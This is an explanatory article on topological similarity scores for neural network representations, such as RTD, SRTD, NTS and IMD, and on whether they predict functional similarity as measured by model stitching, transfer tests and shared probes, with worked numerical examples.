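# Do topological similarity scores predict whether neural networks are functionally alike?

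## What is being compared, and why does a similarity score need a functional check?

Topological similarity scores compare two neural networks by the shape of their internal activity. A neural network passes an input through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which turns numbers from the previous layer into a new number, its activation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), lists several uses for comparing networks at this level, which are studying how networks learn, how width and depth affect them, and how much a model changes when its training data is updated, and choosing which models to combine in an ensemble. Most scores in use are geometric and rely on distances and angles. Topological scores use coarser features, such as how many clusters the activations form, at what distance those clusters merge, and whether the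 activations form a loop or surround a hollow region. Only experiments can show whether such a score also predicts what the networks can do.

### Activations as a cloud of points

A layer's representation is a table of its neurons' activations on a set of inputs. For N inputs and D neurons, the table has N rows, one per input, and D columns, one per neuron. Each row is a list of D coordinates, so the table also describes a cloud of N points in D-dimensional space.

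Two separately trained networks, A and B, might each have a layer with two neurons and process the same four photographs, two of cats and two of trucks. Network A puts the cats at (0, 1) and (0, 2) and the trucks at (4, 1) and (4, 2). Network B puts the cats at (2, 0) and (4, 0) and the trucks at (2, 8) and (4, 8). Every photograph has different coordinates in the two networks, but B's activations are A's with the two neurons swapped and every value doubled. In both networks, each cat is four times as far from the nearest truck as from the other cat.

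The order of the neurons is arbitrary, so a swap like this one is meaningless, but a comparison of raw coordinates would count it as a difference. Two layers may also have different widths, which makes a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison impossible. Every similarity score therefore ignores some transformations by design, and researchers disagree about which ones. According to Klabunde and colleagues, some researchers want scores to ignore every invertible linear transformation, because the next linear layer could undo it. Others reply that such a score would rate practically any two representations as identical once a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, and that invariance to rotations and reflections is a better guide to which differences matter in practice.

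Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA), the most widely used geometric score, avoids coordinates by comparing tables of pairwise similarities. For each network one computes the similarity of every input to every other input, usually the dot product of their rows after subtracting each neuron's mean. This gives an N-by-N table S for one network and S′ for the other, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(S,S')}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(S,S)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(S',S')}}$$

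where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and adds up the products (a constant factor cancels). The result lies between 0 and 1. It ignores rotation, reflection, the order of the neurons and uniform scaling, so A and B score exactly 1.

### Persistent homology

Topological scores start from the same cloud of points but discard more information about it. They are usually motivated by the manifold hypothesis, which holds that the points lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. That surface may be in several pieces and may have holes.

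Persistent homology is the standard way to find the pieces and holes from a finite sample. For example, suppose twelve points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a distance threshold grows from zero. An edge connects any two points within the threshold of each other. Any three points that all share edges form a filled triangle, any four form a solid tetrahedron, and so on in higher dimensions. This growing object is called the Vietoris–Rips filtration. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) defines the object at threshold t as containing every set of points whose largest pairwise distance is at most t.

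At threshold zero, the ring's twelve points are separate clusters. At 0.52, the distance between neighbours, all twelve edges around the rim appear at once, joining the points into a single cluster and forming a loop. Slightly larger thresholds add more edges near the rim but leave the loop open. At 1.73, edges reach a third of the way round the circle, and the triangles they form cover the centre and fill the loop.

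Homology is the algebra that counts such features by dimension. H0 counts clusters, H1 counts loops that no filled triangles cover, and H2 counts voids, such as the hollow inside a spherical shell. Each feature has a birth, the threshold at which it appears, and a death, the threshold at which it merges into another feature or fills in. The barcode is the list of these birth-to-death intervals, and the persistence diagram plots each interval as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other. The ring's barcode has eleven H0 bars from 0 to 0.52, one H0 bar that never ends, and one long H1 bar from 0.52 to 1.73 that marks the hole. Network A's four photographs give a simpler barcode, in which the two cats merge at 1, as do the two trucks, the two pairs merge at 4, and a negligible loop lasts from 4 to 4.12. People usually interpret long bars as structure and very short ones as sampling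 noise.

A barcode needs only the distances within one point cloud, so the layers being compared can have different widths. *Persistent Convolution* (2026) proposes tests that compare embedding spaces of any dimension, or a model's embedding with a human-drawn diagram of how some concepts relate. It illustrates its method with three rings in a plane. Representation Topology Divergence (RTD), Multi-Scale Intrinsic Distance (IMD) and Normalized Topological Similarity (NTS) each reduce a comparison of shapes to a single number.

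### Tests of function

A functional test measures what a representation can be used for, regardless of where its points lie. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two representations functionally similar if predictors trained on one work on the other, possibly after a transformation that aligns the two spaces.

Model stitching joins the lower layers of one frozen network, A, to the upper layers of another, B, through a small trainable map, usually an affine one (a linear map plus a shift). *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) asks whether B can achieve its task using A's representations. The stitching penalty is the joined network's error minus B's error, so a penalty near zero means that B can.

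Transfer tests compare networks on a task they weren't trained on, such as telling bird species apart. Researchers freeze each network, train a small classifier on its representation, and compare the resulting accuracies.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts one property from a frozen representation, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. To test whether two networks can share a probe, one trains it on network A's representation, fits a map from B's representation to A's, and measures the same probe's accuracy on B's mapped representation.

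Klabunde and colleagues use "functional" more broadly, for any comparison of outputs. The simplest such comparison is disagreement, the share of inputs on which two classifiers choose different labels. Disagreement is easy to measure, and much of the existing evidence on topological scores concerns it. However, it covers only the final labels on one task.

### How shape and function come apart

Two more imaginary networks show that the barcode and the functional tests can disagree. Network C is A with the first neuron's activations divided by four. Network D has the same four positions as A, but the cats are at opposite corners of the rectangle.

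| Network | Cats | Trucks | Clusters merge at | CKA with A | Can an affine map recover A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1), (0, 2) | (4, 1), (4, 2) | 1, 1, 4 | 1 | – |
| B | (2, 0), (4, 0) | (2, 8), (4, 8) | 2, 2, 8 | 1 | yes |
| C | (0, 1), (0, 2) | (1, 1), (1, 2) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | yes |
| D | (0, 1), (4, 2) | (4, 1), (0, 2) | 1, 1, 4 | 0.004 | no |

C's barcode no longer shows the gap between cats and trucks, but a stitching map can correct for the change by multiplying one neuron by four, so the penalty is zero. D has exactly the same barcode as A, but no linear probe can separate its cats from its trucks. CKA detects the change in D because it uses information about which point belongs to which photograph. A barcode alone omits that information, though some topological scores include it.

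The four-point example proves only that such cases are possible. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out how much freedom there is in two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by a weight matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden representation and then by $W_2$ to get the output. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, multiplies the hidden representation by $Q$ but leaves the output the same for every input. The full set of lowest-error solutions allows even more freedom, because the hidden layer can also carry input directions that are irrelevant to the task, provided the output weights cancel them. On a task that assigns items to places in a hierarchy, they choose weights that reach the lowest possible error while the hidden activations of the items trace the shape of an elephant, so a barcode of that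 layer would describe the elephant. Networks with the same hidden layer can also compute different functions if their $W_2$ differs.

The same analysis limits what can be concluded from the elephant example. Among the solutions with the smallest weights, the training data fully determine the table of pairwise similarities in the hidden layer. Braun and colleagues also find that networks must use such task-specific representations to be robust to noise in their parameters, but not to be robust to noise in their input or to generalise well. If ordinary training favours these constrained solutions, which seems plausible, shape would track function more closely than the elephant example suggests, though the algebra does not establish how closely in the networks people actually train.

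Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations hold exactly the same information about the input, they are functionally similar for every task whose answer the input determines. The converse fails, because two networks can discard different irrelevant details and still serve the same task. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a high topological similarity score means functional similarity, because two representations can share a barcode without holding the same information. For example, a network that sorts pictures only by colour and one that sorts them only by outline can both produce two tight clusters the same distance apart.

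Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one "generally cannot expect functional and representational measures to correlate". The one exception they allow is that two networks' representations must differ at some layer if the networks behave very differently and the final classification layer cannot account for the difference.

Experiments with CKA support this warning. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* reports that CKA values do not necessarily indicate how well a stitched network performs, and that stitchings that perform well can differ in CKA. *Do Neural Networks Trained with Topological Features Learn Different Internal Representations?* (2022) compares classifiers trained on raw images with classifiers trained on persistence images, a picture-like encoding of the persistence diagram. The two kinds of network look clearly different when compared by CKA, but much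 less so when compared by stitching. At intermediate layers of networks for the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 8, the difference measured by stitching disappears in one direction. The lower layers of a persistence-image network perform as well when stitched to the upper layers of a raw-image network as when stitched to those of another persistence-image network.

Stitching also has faults. For example, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) shows that a stitched network can perform well on activations far outside the receiving network's normal range. But *Model Stitching* (2023) argues that stitching has the advantage of giving its results as accuracy, which people know how to interpret.

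### Shape, behaviour, mechanism

Research on similarity scores tends to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a score detects changes in shape, that it tracks behaviour, and that it tracks shared mechanism.

Synthetic data can establish the claim about shape. In *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared 300 points in a single cluster with versions split into two to twelve clusters around a circle. NTS and a symmetric version of RTD showed increasing dissimilarity as the number of clusters grew. CKA barely changed, and RTD-lite, a variant of RTD that takes less compute, moved in the wrong direction. This is good evidence that NTS detects a kind of change that CKA largely misses. But the experiment used no neural networks, so it provides no evidence about whether networks behave alike.

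Testing whether a similarity score predicts behaviour requires pairs of real networks and a functional test. Wang and Hu also trained ten small image classifiers from different random seeds and averaged the layer-by-layer scores over all 45 pairs. The topological scores show a sharp break at the final pooling layer, where the network aggregates over the whole image, but CKA does not. Wang and Hu call the break a functional shift, which can suggest more than the evidence shows. The architecture does perform a different operation at that layer, but the heatmaps measure shape, and they report no stitching or probing results alongside them.

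The claim that two networks share a mechanism is even stronger, because it means they reach their answers through the same intermediate steps. Two networks could be stitched together without loss and still differ in those steps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats the equivalence of mechanistic explanations as a separate problem and representation similarity as a related field.

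These distinctions matter in practice because people hope to use the scores on models they need to check. Wang and Hu name model auditing among the possible benefits of their work, and *Persistent Convolution* presents its topological comparisons as alignment tests. Suppose an auditor has a probe that detects some unwanted property in one model's activations and wants to reuse it on the model's successor. The auditor can't conclude anything about the probe from an NTS of 0.9 between the two models until somebody has measured how often probes carry over at 0.9 and how often at 0.5. A low score wouldn't justify discarding the probe either, because the successor might be related to the original as C is to A.

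The missing evidence is a statistical relationship across many pairs of networks. A study could compute a topological score and CKA for each pair, and run a functional test such as stitching. It would then test whether the topological score predicts the stitching penalty for pairs not used to fit the prediction, and whether CKA and the topological score together predict it better than CKA alone. A score could easily pass the first test and fail the second, because networks with similar training probably resemble each other on almost any measure, in which case an auditor would already have learned as much from CKA.

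## How do persistence-based scores compare two networks?

Every topological comparison starts from the pairwise distances between inputs in each network. An unpaired score then reduces each network's cloud of points to a summary of its shape, such as a barcode, and compares the two summaries. A paired score also uses the fact that row i of both representations comes from the same input, so it can detect whether the same inputs cluster together in both networks.

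A small example shows why the pairing matters. Four inputs, a1, a2, b1 and b2, pass through two networks that each have a layer with a single neuron. In network one, that neuron's activations for the four inputs are 0, 1, 10 and 11. In network two they are 0, 10, 1 and 11, so a1 is next to b1, and a2 is next to b2. Any cut-off between 1 and 10 separates the a's from the b's in network one. In network two, the same cut-off classifies only two of the four inputs correctly, and no cut-off classifies more than three correctly.

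### Distances between barcodes

The usual way to compare two barcodes is to match up their bars. Matching one bar to another costs the change in birth or the change in death, whichever is larger. A bar may also go unmatched, at a cost of half its length. The bottleneck distance is the largest single cost in the best available matching, and the p-Wasserstein distance combines all the costs, so that many small differences add up:

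$$d_B=\min_{\eta}\max_{x}\lVert x-\eta(x)\rVert_\infty,\qquad W_p=\Bigl(\min_{\eta}\sum_{x}\lVert x-\eta(x)\rVert_\infty^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

Here x runs over the bars, written as (birth, death) pairs, and η over the possible matchings. For example, the clusters of photographs in network A merged at 1, 1 and 4, and those in the squashed network C at 1, 1 and 1. The optimal matching joins the two pairs of identical bars. The other two bars stay unmatched and contribute 2 and 0.5. The H0 bottleneck distance is the larger of these, 2, and the 1-Wasserstein distance is their sum, 2.5.

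The interleaving distance equals the bottleneck distance, although it is defined quite differently. It is the smallest ε for which the features of each cloud at threshold t map into the features of the other at t + ε, provided that mapping to the other cloud and back has the same effect as raising the original threshold by 2ε.

This definition makes the stability theorem easy to prove. Suppose the distance between any two inputs differs by at most ε from one network to the other. Then any link, triangle or tetrahedron present at threshold t in one network is present by t + ε in the other. The two filtrations are therefore ε-interleaved, so the bottleneck distance between their barcodes is at most ε. If noise changes each distance in the ring of twelve points by at most 0.01, the long loop bar from 0.52 to 1.73 keeps a length of at least 1.19, and only bars shorter than about 0.02 can appear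 or vanish.

Small changes in distances thus give small changes in barcodes, but large changes in distances can leave a barcode unchanged. In the four-input example, the distance between a1 and b1 falls from 10 to 1, but the set of positions is the same in both networks. Both H0 barcodes therefore have bars ending at 1, 1 and 9, and every unpaired distance between the networks is zero.

### IMD

IMD is also unpaired, but it measures shape by how heat would spread through the cloud, without computing persistent homology. Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues (2019), in *The Shape of Data*, link each point to its nearest neighbours, five by default, and ignore how long the links are. If A is the table of links and D is the diagonal table that counts each point's links, the graph's normalised Laplacian is $L = I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The score compares the two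 graphs' heat-kernel traces:

$$\mathrm{hkt}(t)=\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i t},\qquad \mathrm{IMD}(X,Y)=\sup_{t>0}\,e^{-2(t+1/t)}\,\bigl|\mathrm{hkt}_X(t)-\mathrm{hkt}_Y(t)\bigr|$$

The trace describes a walker that starts at some point in the graph and steps along links at random moments. It is the probability that the walker is back at its start at time t, summed over all starting points. At t = 0 this sum equals the number of points, and after a very long time it equals the number of disconnected pieces in the graph.

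The factor in front of the difference gives the most weight to medium scales. It peaks at t = 1, where it equals 0.018, and falls to about two billionths by t = 10. A difference in the number of pieces therefore affects IMD only to the extent that it already shows up at moderate t. Moving clusters further apart doesn't change IMD at all once every point's five nearest neighbours lie within its own cluster, because the graph stays the same.

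Unpaired scores are still useful when no pairing exists. Tsitsulin and colleagues used IMD to compare word embeddings in 16 languages with different vocabularies, and related languages scored as close together. But two networks that process the same inputs have a pairing, and unpaired scores discard it, along with the information that distinguishes the networks in the four-input example.

### RTD, step by step

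Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Topology Divergence*, designed RTD to use that information. The calculation has six steps.

1. Draw a sample of inputs, 500 by default, and compute the table of pairwise distances in each network. Call the tables $w$ and $\tilde w$.
2. Divide each table by its own 0.9 quantile, the value that 90% of its distances do not exceed, so that a network with larger activations doesn't look different for that reason alone.
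3. Take the smaller of the two distances for every pair of inputs. The resulting table, $\min(w,\tilde w)$, describes a union graph, in which two inputs are linked at threshold t if either network puts them within t of each other.
4. Combine $w$ and the union into one larger auxiliary table, $m$.
5. Compute the H1 barcode of $m$, known as the cross-barcode, and add up the lengths of its bars.
6. Swap the two networks, repeat, and average the two sums. Then average over about ten samples.

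The auxiliary table is the least obvious part:

$$m=\begin{pmatrix} w & (w^{+})^{\top} & 0\\ w^{+} & \min(w,\tilde w) & +\infty\\ 0 & +\infty & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

where $w^{+}$ is $w$ with every entry above the diagonal set to infinity. For N inputs, $m$ describes 2N + 1 points. Each input has one copy with network one's distances and a second copy with the union's distances, and the two copies are at distance zero from each other. The remaining point, O, is at distance zero from every copy of the first kind.

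O turns a disagreement about clusters into a loop. In the four-input example (before the division in step 2), the union links a1 to b1 at threshold 1, because they are that close in network two. This closes a loop from O to a1, to a1's second copy, along the new link to b1's second copy, to b1 and back to O. The loop is not filled until a1's cluster connects to b1's in network one, at threshold 9. The disagreement therefore appears as an H1 bar from 1 to 9.

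The union's four shortest links, a1–a2, a2–b2, b2–b1 and b1–a1, also form a loop at threshold 1 that neither network has by itself. The loop fills in at 9, which adds another bar of length 8 and brings the total to 16 in each direction. The 0.9 quantile is 10.5 in both networks, so RTD is 16/10.5, or 1.52.

Barannikov and colleagues prove that two networks have identical barcodes, with matching features in the same places, if the sums are zero for every dimension of the cross-barcode and in both directions. The RTD score they usually report, however, uses only H1 of the auxiliary table. When that score is zero, the same inputs form the same clusters at every threshold, but one network may have a loop that the other lacks.

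For instance, suppose four inputs lie at the corners of a unit square in one network and at the corners of a regular tetrahedron with unit edges in the other. A fifth input lies at distance 10 from all four in both networks, so the 0.9 quantiles of the distances are equal. The square has a loop that lasts from 1 to 1.41, and the tetrahedron has none. The union matches the tetrahedron, so it contains no loop that either network is missing, and the usual RTD is zero, although the H2 cross-barcode would show the difference. Yet the networks differ functionally. A linear probe can read any property of the four inputs from the tetrahedron, but it can't read a property from the square if that property holds only for two opposite corners.

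### RTD-lite

The barcode calculation in RTD becomes slow as the sample grows. Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, drop the loops and keep only the disagreements about clusters, which need nothing more than minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of N − 1 links with the smallest total length that connects all N points. Its links are exactly the ones that merge clusters as the threshold grows, so its total length, written MST, equals the sum of the finite H0 bars. The score in one direction is

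$$\text{RTD-lite}(w,\tilde w)=\mathrm{MST}(w)-\mathrm{MST}(\min(w,\tilde w))$$

after the same division by 0.9 quantiles. The formula gives the total length of a set of bars, one for each link in the union's tree. Each bar starts when two clusters merge in the union and ends when network one also connects them.

In the four-input example, network one's tree has links of length 1, 1 and 9, for a total of 11. The union's tree has three links of length 1, for a total of 3. The difference is 8, or 0.76 when divided by 10.5, and it is the same in both directions.

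When Tulchinskii and colleagues compared representations of all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, RTD-lite took 3.75 minutes and CKA took 36 minutes, while RTD ran out of memory. However, RTD-lite ignores holes, so it compares little besides nested clusterings.

### SRTD and NTS

Wang and Hu object that RTD is an average of two different numbers. When they compared a single cluster of points with two separated clusters, RTD in one direction exceeded RTD in the other by 13.1, and the gap was still 7.7 with twelve clusters. For RTD-lite, such a gap equals MST(w) − MST($\tilde w$), because the union cancels when one direction is subtracted from the other. This is a difference in total tree length and has nothing to do with which inputs are neighbours.

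Their remedy, Symmetric Representation Topology Divergence (SRTD), compares the union with an intersection graph, in which two inputs are linked at threshold t only if both networks put them within t. The order of the networks no longer matters, and one barcode replaces two. The cheaper version is

$$\text{SRTD-lite}=\mathrm{MST}(\max(w,\tilde w))-\mathrm{MST}(\min(w,\tilde w))$$

In the four-input example this is 29 − 3 = 26, or 2.48 after normalisation. SRTD is also faster than RTD. When Wang and Hu trained a network to compress images of clothing while preserving their topology, training took 3,494 seconds with SRTD in the objective and 7,209 seconds with RTD.

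SRTD still has no upper limit, and it grows with the number of inputs, so a value of 26 means little without the sample size. A few long bars can also account for most of the total. In one comparison of two language models on 1,000 text samples, Wang and Hu found that a single bar dominated the score.

NTS avoids both problems by using ranks. One computes a minimum spanning tree for each network and pools the links of the two trees into a set of core pairs. NTS is the Spearman correlation, across the core pairs, between network one's values and network two's. Spearman correlation replaces each value by its rank and then computes an ordinary correlation, so the result lies between −1 and 1. The two forms of NTS differ in the value they use for each pair:

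- NTS-E uses the distance between the two inputs.
- NTS-M uses their merge time, the threshold at which they first belong to the same cluster.

The five core pairs in the four-input example are a1–a2, b1–b2, a2–b1, a1–b1 and a2–b2. Their distances, in that order, are 1, 1, 9, 10 and 10 in network one and 10, 10, 9, 1 and 1 in network two. The two networks rank the pairs in exactly opposite orders, so NTS-E is −1. The pairs' merge times are 1, 1, 9, 9 and 9 in network one and 9, 9, 9, 1 and 1 in network two, so NTS-M is −0.67.

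NTS-E is stricter than NTS-M. Wang and Hu prove that NTS-M must be 1 whenever NTS-E is 1, but the converse is false. For example, three inputs could lie at 0, 1 and 3 in one network and at 1, 0 and 3 in the other. In both networks, the first two inputs merge at a distance of 1 and the third joins them at 2, so NTS-M is 1. But the third input is nearest to the second in one network and to the first in the other, so NTS-E is only 0.5.

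Ranks have a drawback too, because they discard the size of the gaps between points. Suppose a third network places a1, a2, b1 and b2 at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.1. The wide gap between the a's and the b's has almost disappeared, but it is still the last gap to close, so both forms of NTS rate this network as identical to network one. RTD-lite, averaged over the two directions, gives 0.51. NTS can establish that two networks merge their clusters in the same order, but it doesn't measure how well separated those clusters are, which could matter a good deal for a probe trained on noisy data.

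It is also debatable how topological NTS-E is. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), an older method from neuroscience, rank-correlates all the pairwise distances in two representations. NTS-E does the same for at most 1,998 of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 inputs, and uses topology only to select those pairs.

### What each score ignores

Each score's definition determines which changes to one network leave the score the same. The table assumes Euclidean distances and exact calculation. In it, "Changes" means the score can change, but not necessarily in every case.

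| Change to one network | Bottleneck, Wasserstein | IMD | RTD, RTD-lite, SRTD | NTS | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, reflect or shift the cloud, or reorder the neurons | same | same | same | same | same |
| Multiply all activations by one constant | changes | same | same | same | same |
| Stretch the distances unevenly but keep their order | changes | same | changes | same | changes |
| Rescale a single neuron, or apply another invertible linear map | changes | changes | changes | changes | changes |
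| Shuffle which input has which position | same | same | changes | changes | changes |

Shuffling the inputs can make a probe fail without changing any unpaired score, as networks A and D showed. Paired scores detect the shuffling, but so does CKA, which gives the two networks in the four-input example a similarity of 0.04.

Invertible linear maps cause the opposite problem, because a stitching map can undo them but they can change all of these scores. For the photograph networks, RTD-lite is 0.60 between A and C, whose difference stitching would remove completely, and not much higher, at 0.73, between A and D, whose difference stitching couldn't remove at all.

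Because of this sensitivity, a reported NTS value depends partly on preprocessing. When Wang and Hu applied NTS to language models, they first standardised every neuron to the same mean and spread. Without that step, the scores were surprisingly low, especially for the Llama models.

### The first tests

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity scores that includes IMD and RTD, observes that researchers usually justify a new score by the theoretical or practical properties they want it to have, and that such a score may still miss specific practical differences between models. Early work on RTD justified it this way. RTD's developers wanted a score that responds to changes in topology, and they tested it on artificial points whose topology they controlled.

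Barannikov and colleagues ran the clusters test four years before Wang and Hu repeated it. They measured the difference between the single cluster of 300 points and each split version, and checked whether it grew with the number of clusters. Kendall's rank correlation measures this, and is 1 for a score that always rises and −1 for one that always falls. The correlation was 1.0 for RTD, 0.23 for CKA and 0.43 for IMD, even though they averaged IMD over 100 runs to reduce its noise.

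The rings test gave a less one-sided result. It compared 500 points on five concentric rings with five versions that had from five rings down to one. RTD and IMD both scored 0.8, and CKA scored −0.2. With only five comparisons, 0.8 means that a single pair was out of order. Both topological scores did better than CKA, but the test gives no reason to prefer RTD to IMD.

RTD-lite does well on the rings, but on the clusters it falls when it should rise. Wang and Hu present this reversal as an anomaly and as evidence that a sound score needs the intersection graph, since SRTD-lite rises correctly. Tulchinskii and colleagues had reported the reversal a year earlier and suggested that many clusters spaced around a circle begin to resemble a single cluster again.

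The normalisation step, which is supposed to remove irrelevant differences of scale, may also contribute to the error. A spanning tree on 300 points has 299 links, and at most 11 of them run between clusters. Moving the clusters apart raises the 0.9 quantile, and dividing by that quantile shrinks all the links inside the clusters. Those links are already shortest when a few clusters hold many points each. Much of the score probably comes from this shrinkage, which would make the score largest for two clusters and smaller for twelve. Normalisation could have similar effects on real networks whose clusters differ in tightness.

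The clusters test assumes that twelve clusters should be further from one cluster than two are. This isn't mathematically necessary, and for many purposes the first split would be the important one. Even if the assumption is right, both tests check sensitivity to shape, not to function.

Tulchinskii and colleagues ran a test closer to real use on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. For each layer of one classifier, they used the scores to find the corresponding layer of another. RTD and RTD-lite were right 98% of the time and CKA 96%, a small advantage on a task that all three nearly solve. Matching layers is also easier than showing that one could replace the other. Among the results published with RTD, its high correlation with disagreement between networks' predictions bears most directly on behaviour.

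## What do stitching, transfer and shared probes measure, and when do they mislead?

If a topological score fails to predict the stitching penalty, either the score or the penalty may be flawed. The most common form of stitching can rate a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself, and it can succeed when clusters of random noise replace the lower network's activations. Transfer tests and shared probes also have weaknesses, so a fair evaluation of a topological score depends on which version of each test one uses.

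### How to stitch two networks

In symbols, a stitched network runs A's layers up to layer l, written $A_{\le l}$, then a map s from some small family S, and then B's layers after layer m, written $B_{>m}$. If E is the error on the task, the stitching penalty is

$$P_{A\to B}=\min_{s\in S}E\bigl(B_{>m}\circ s\circ A_{\le l}\bigr)-E(B)$$

A penalty of three percentage points means that B makes three more mistakes per hundred inputs with A's lower layers than with its own. The penalty can also be negative, which means that B makes fewer mistakes with A's lower layers. The search for s may stop at a poor solution, so the measured penalty can be too high.

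The family S determines which differences the stitching map can correct. For fully connected layers, it usually contains all affine maps, $s(z)=Mz+c$. Convolutional networks represent each image as a grid of positions with a set of channels at each one. Researchers usually stitch these networks with a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channels at every position. For a layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, this map has 4,160 adjustable numbers, while an unrestricted affine map would have more than four billion. In transformers, which process a sequence of tokens such as words or image patches, the same affine map applies to every token.

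Because of this restriction, a stitch can fail even when topological scores don't change. Shuffling the grid positions in A's layer the same way for every image leaves the distances between images unchanged, so RTD, NTS and CKA stay the same. But a 1×1 convolution can't put the grid back in order, so the stitch will usually fail. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, make this point about CKA and count it in favour of stitching, because the shuffled layer has lost its spatial structure. Almudévar and Ortega avoid this mismatch by restricting their analysis of CKA to fully connected networks.

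### The case for stitching

Bansal and colleagues asked whether successful networks each learn different representations or all learn roughly the same ones. They trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. The pairs included ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcut connections) of several widths and depths, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer. Stitching the two networks in a pair together, at any layer, lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

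They also stitched networks that had learned their features without labels into networks trained with labels. On CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded 3%, although CKA between the same networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. Someone who saw only a CKA of 0.35 would probably have expected the stitch to fail.

Stitching can also distinguish a better representation from one that is merely different. Bansal and colleagues replaced the lower layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, and the first network's accuracy improved. CKA, NTS, SRTD and the usual averaged RTD can't show which representation is better, because they give the same value whichever network comes first.

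Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one to test whether the map could solve the task by itself. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so a 1×1 convolution isn't powerful enough to make up for useless features.

Csiszárik and colleagues, in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found similar compatibility in three other convolutional architectures. When they trained the map in a ten-layer network, CKA between the mapped activations and B's own fell as the stitched network improved. They then stitched a trained ResNet to itself, starting from a map that changed nothing, and trained the map to reduce CKA without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, while accuracy barely changed. For comparison, stitches between separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92.

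The self-stitching experiment was designed to break CKA, so it doesn't show how often CKA misleads for ordinary pairs. *KLAS* (2026) tests a more practical use, choosing where to join a tiny and a larger version of Swin, a family of image transformers. CKA found 5.5% of the stitches in a reference set, compared with 61.1% for the best existing method and 88.9% for a new score based on KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions. CKA was almost no help here, although the exact figures deserve little weight because the percentages suggest that the reference set had only about 18 stitches.

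*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives some theoretical support for the opposing view by bounding the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, a close relative of CKA. The bound is compatible with the experiments because it limits the error when alignment is high but still allows good stitches when alignment is low.

### Two ways to fit the map

Task loss matching trains the map on the task, adjusting it until B's upper layers give the right labels. (In one variant, B's own outputs replace the labels.) Direct matching ignores the task and fits the map by least squares to reproduce B's activations. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two networks' activations for input i, $y_i$ is the label and $\mathcal L$ is the training loss, the two methods solve

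$$\text{task loss: }\min_{s}\sum_i\mathcal L\bigl(B_{>m}(s(a_i)),\,y_i\bigr)\qquad\text{direct: }\min_{M,c}\sum_i\lVert Ma_i+c-b_i\rVert^2$$

For example, suppose B's layer has a single neuron whose activation is 2 or 3 for cats and 5 or 6 for trucks. B's upper layers output "truck" above 4 and "cat" below it, with more confidence the further the value is from 4. In A, the corresponding neuron is 0 for every cat and 1 for every truck. Direct matching sends A's cats to 2.5 and its trucks to 5.5, midway between B's usual values for each class. With task loss matching, the loss keeps falling as B becomes more confident, so the map might send the cats to −40 and the trucks to 50. Both stitches classify every picture correctly, but the second feeds B activations that B would never produce.

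Direct matching has the opposite weakness and can fail when a good stitch exists. In the experiments of Csiszárik and colleagues, task loss matching nearly preserved B's accuracy at most layers of a ResNet, and even the worst stitch kept 80% of it. Direct matching worked well at some layers but failed badly at others. This can happen because least squares treats all errors of the same size alike, while B's upper layers may discard a large error in one direction and amplify a small one in another.

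A further experiment suggests that topological scores could have the same problem. Csiszárik and colleagues limited both kinds of map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. The direct map kept the directions in which the activations varied most, but it did worse than the map trained on the task. The directions with the most variance are therefore not always the ones that matter most to the upper layers, yet topological scores start from distances, which depend mainly on those directions.

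After direct matching, one can run the mapped activations through B and record the accuracy, or record how closely the map reproduces B's activations. Only the accuracy can serve as a check on topological similarity scores, because it measures function, while the closeness of the match is another geometric score.

### Good stitches between unlike layers

Hernandez and colleagues, in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets with between 10 and 18 layers. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining each block of one network to each block of the other. A layer of one network stitched well into almost every layer of the other at the same relative depth or earlier, however far apart in depth the two layers were. The researchers had expected each layer to match only one or two layers at a similar depth.

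Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers may contain everything that B needs, since the class of the image is enough to get the label right. Alternatively, the map may be "hacking" B by producing unnatural activations that happen to trigger the right answer. The team measured how far the mapped activations were from B's own, but the distances weren't large enough to settle the question.

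A stitching result depends partly on the map and the task. If the map could be any function, early layers should be more useful than late ones. Almudévar and Ortega point out that a layer's input can always stand in for its output, because the layer itself is a suitable map, but the output may have lost information. Hernandez and colleagues saw the reverse because a 1×1 convolution can't replace several missing layers, and because classification doesn't need most of the detail that late layers discard.

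The stitching result also depends on which network supplies the early layers. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 networks and found that many stitched well in one direction and badly in the other. They recommend stitching both ways and keeping the worse result.

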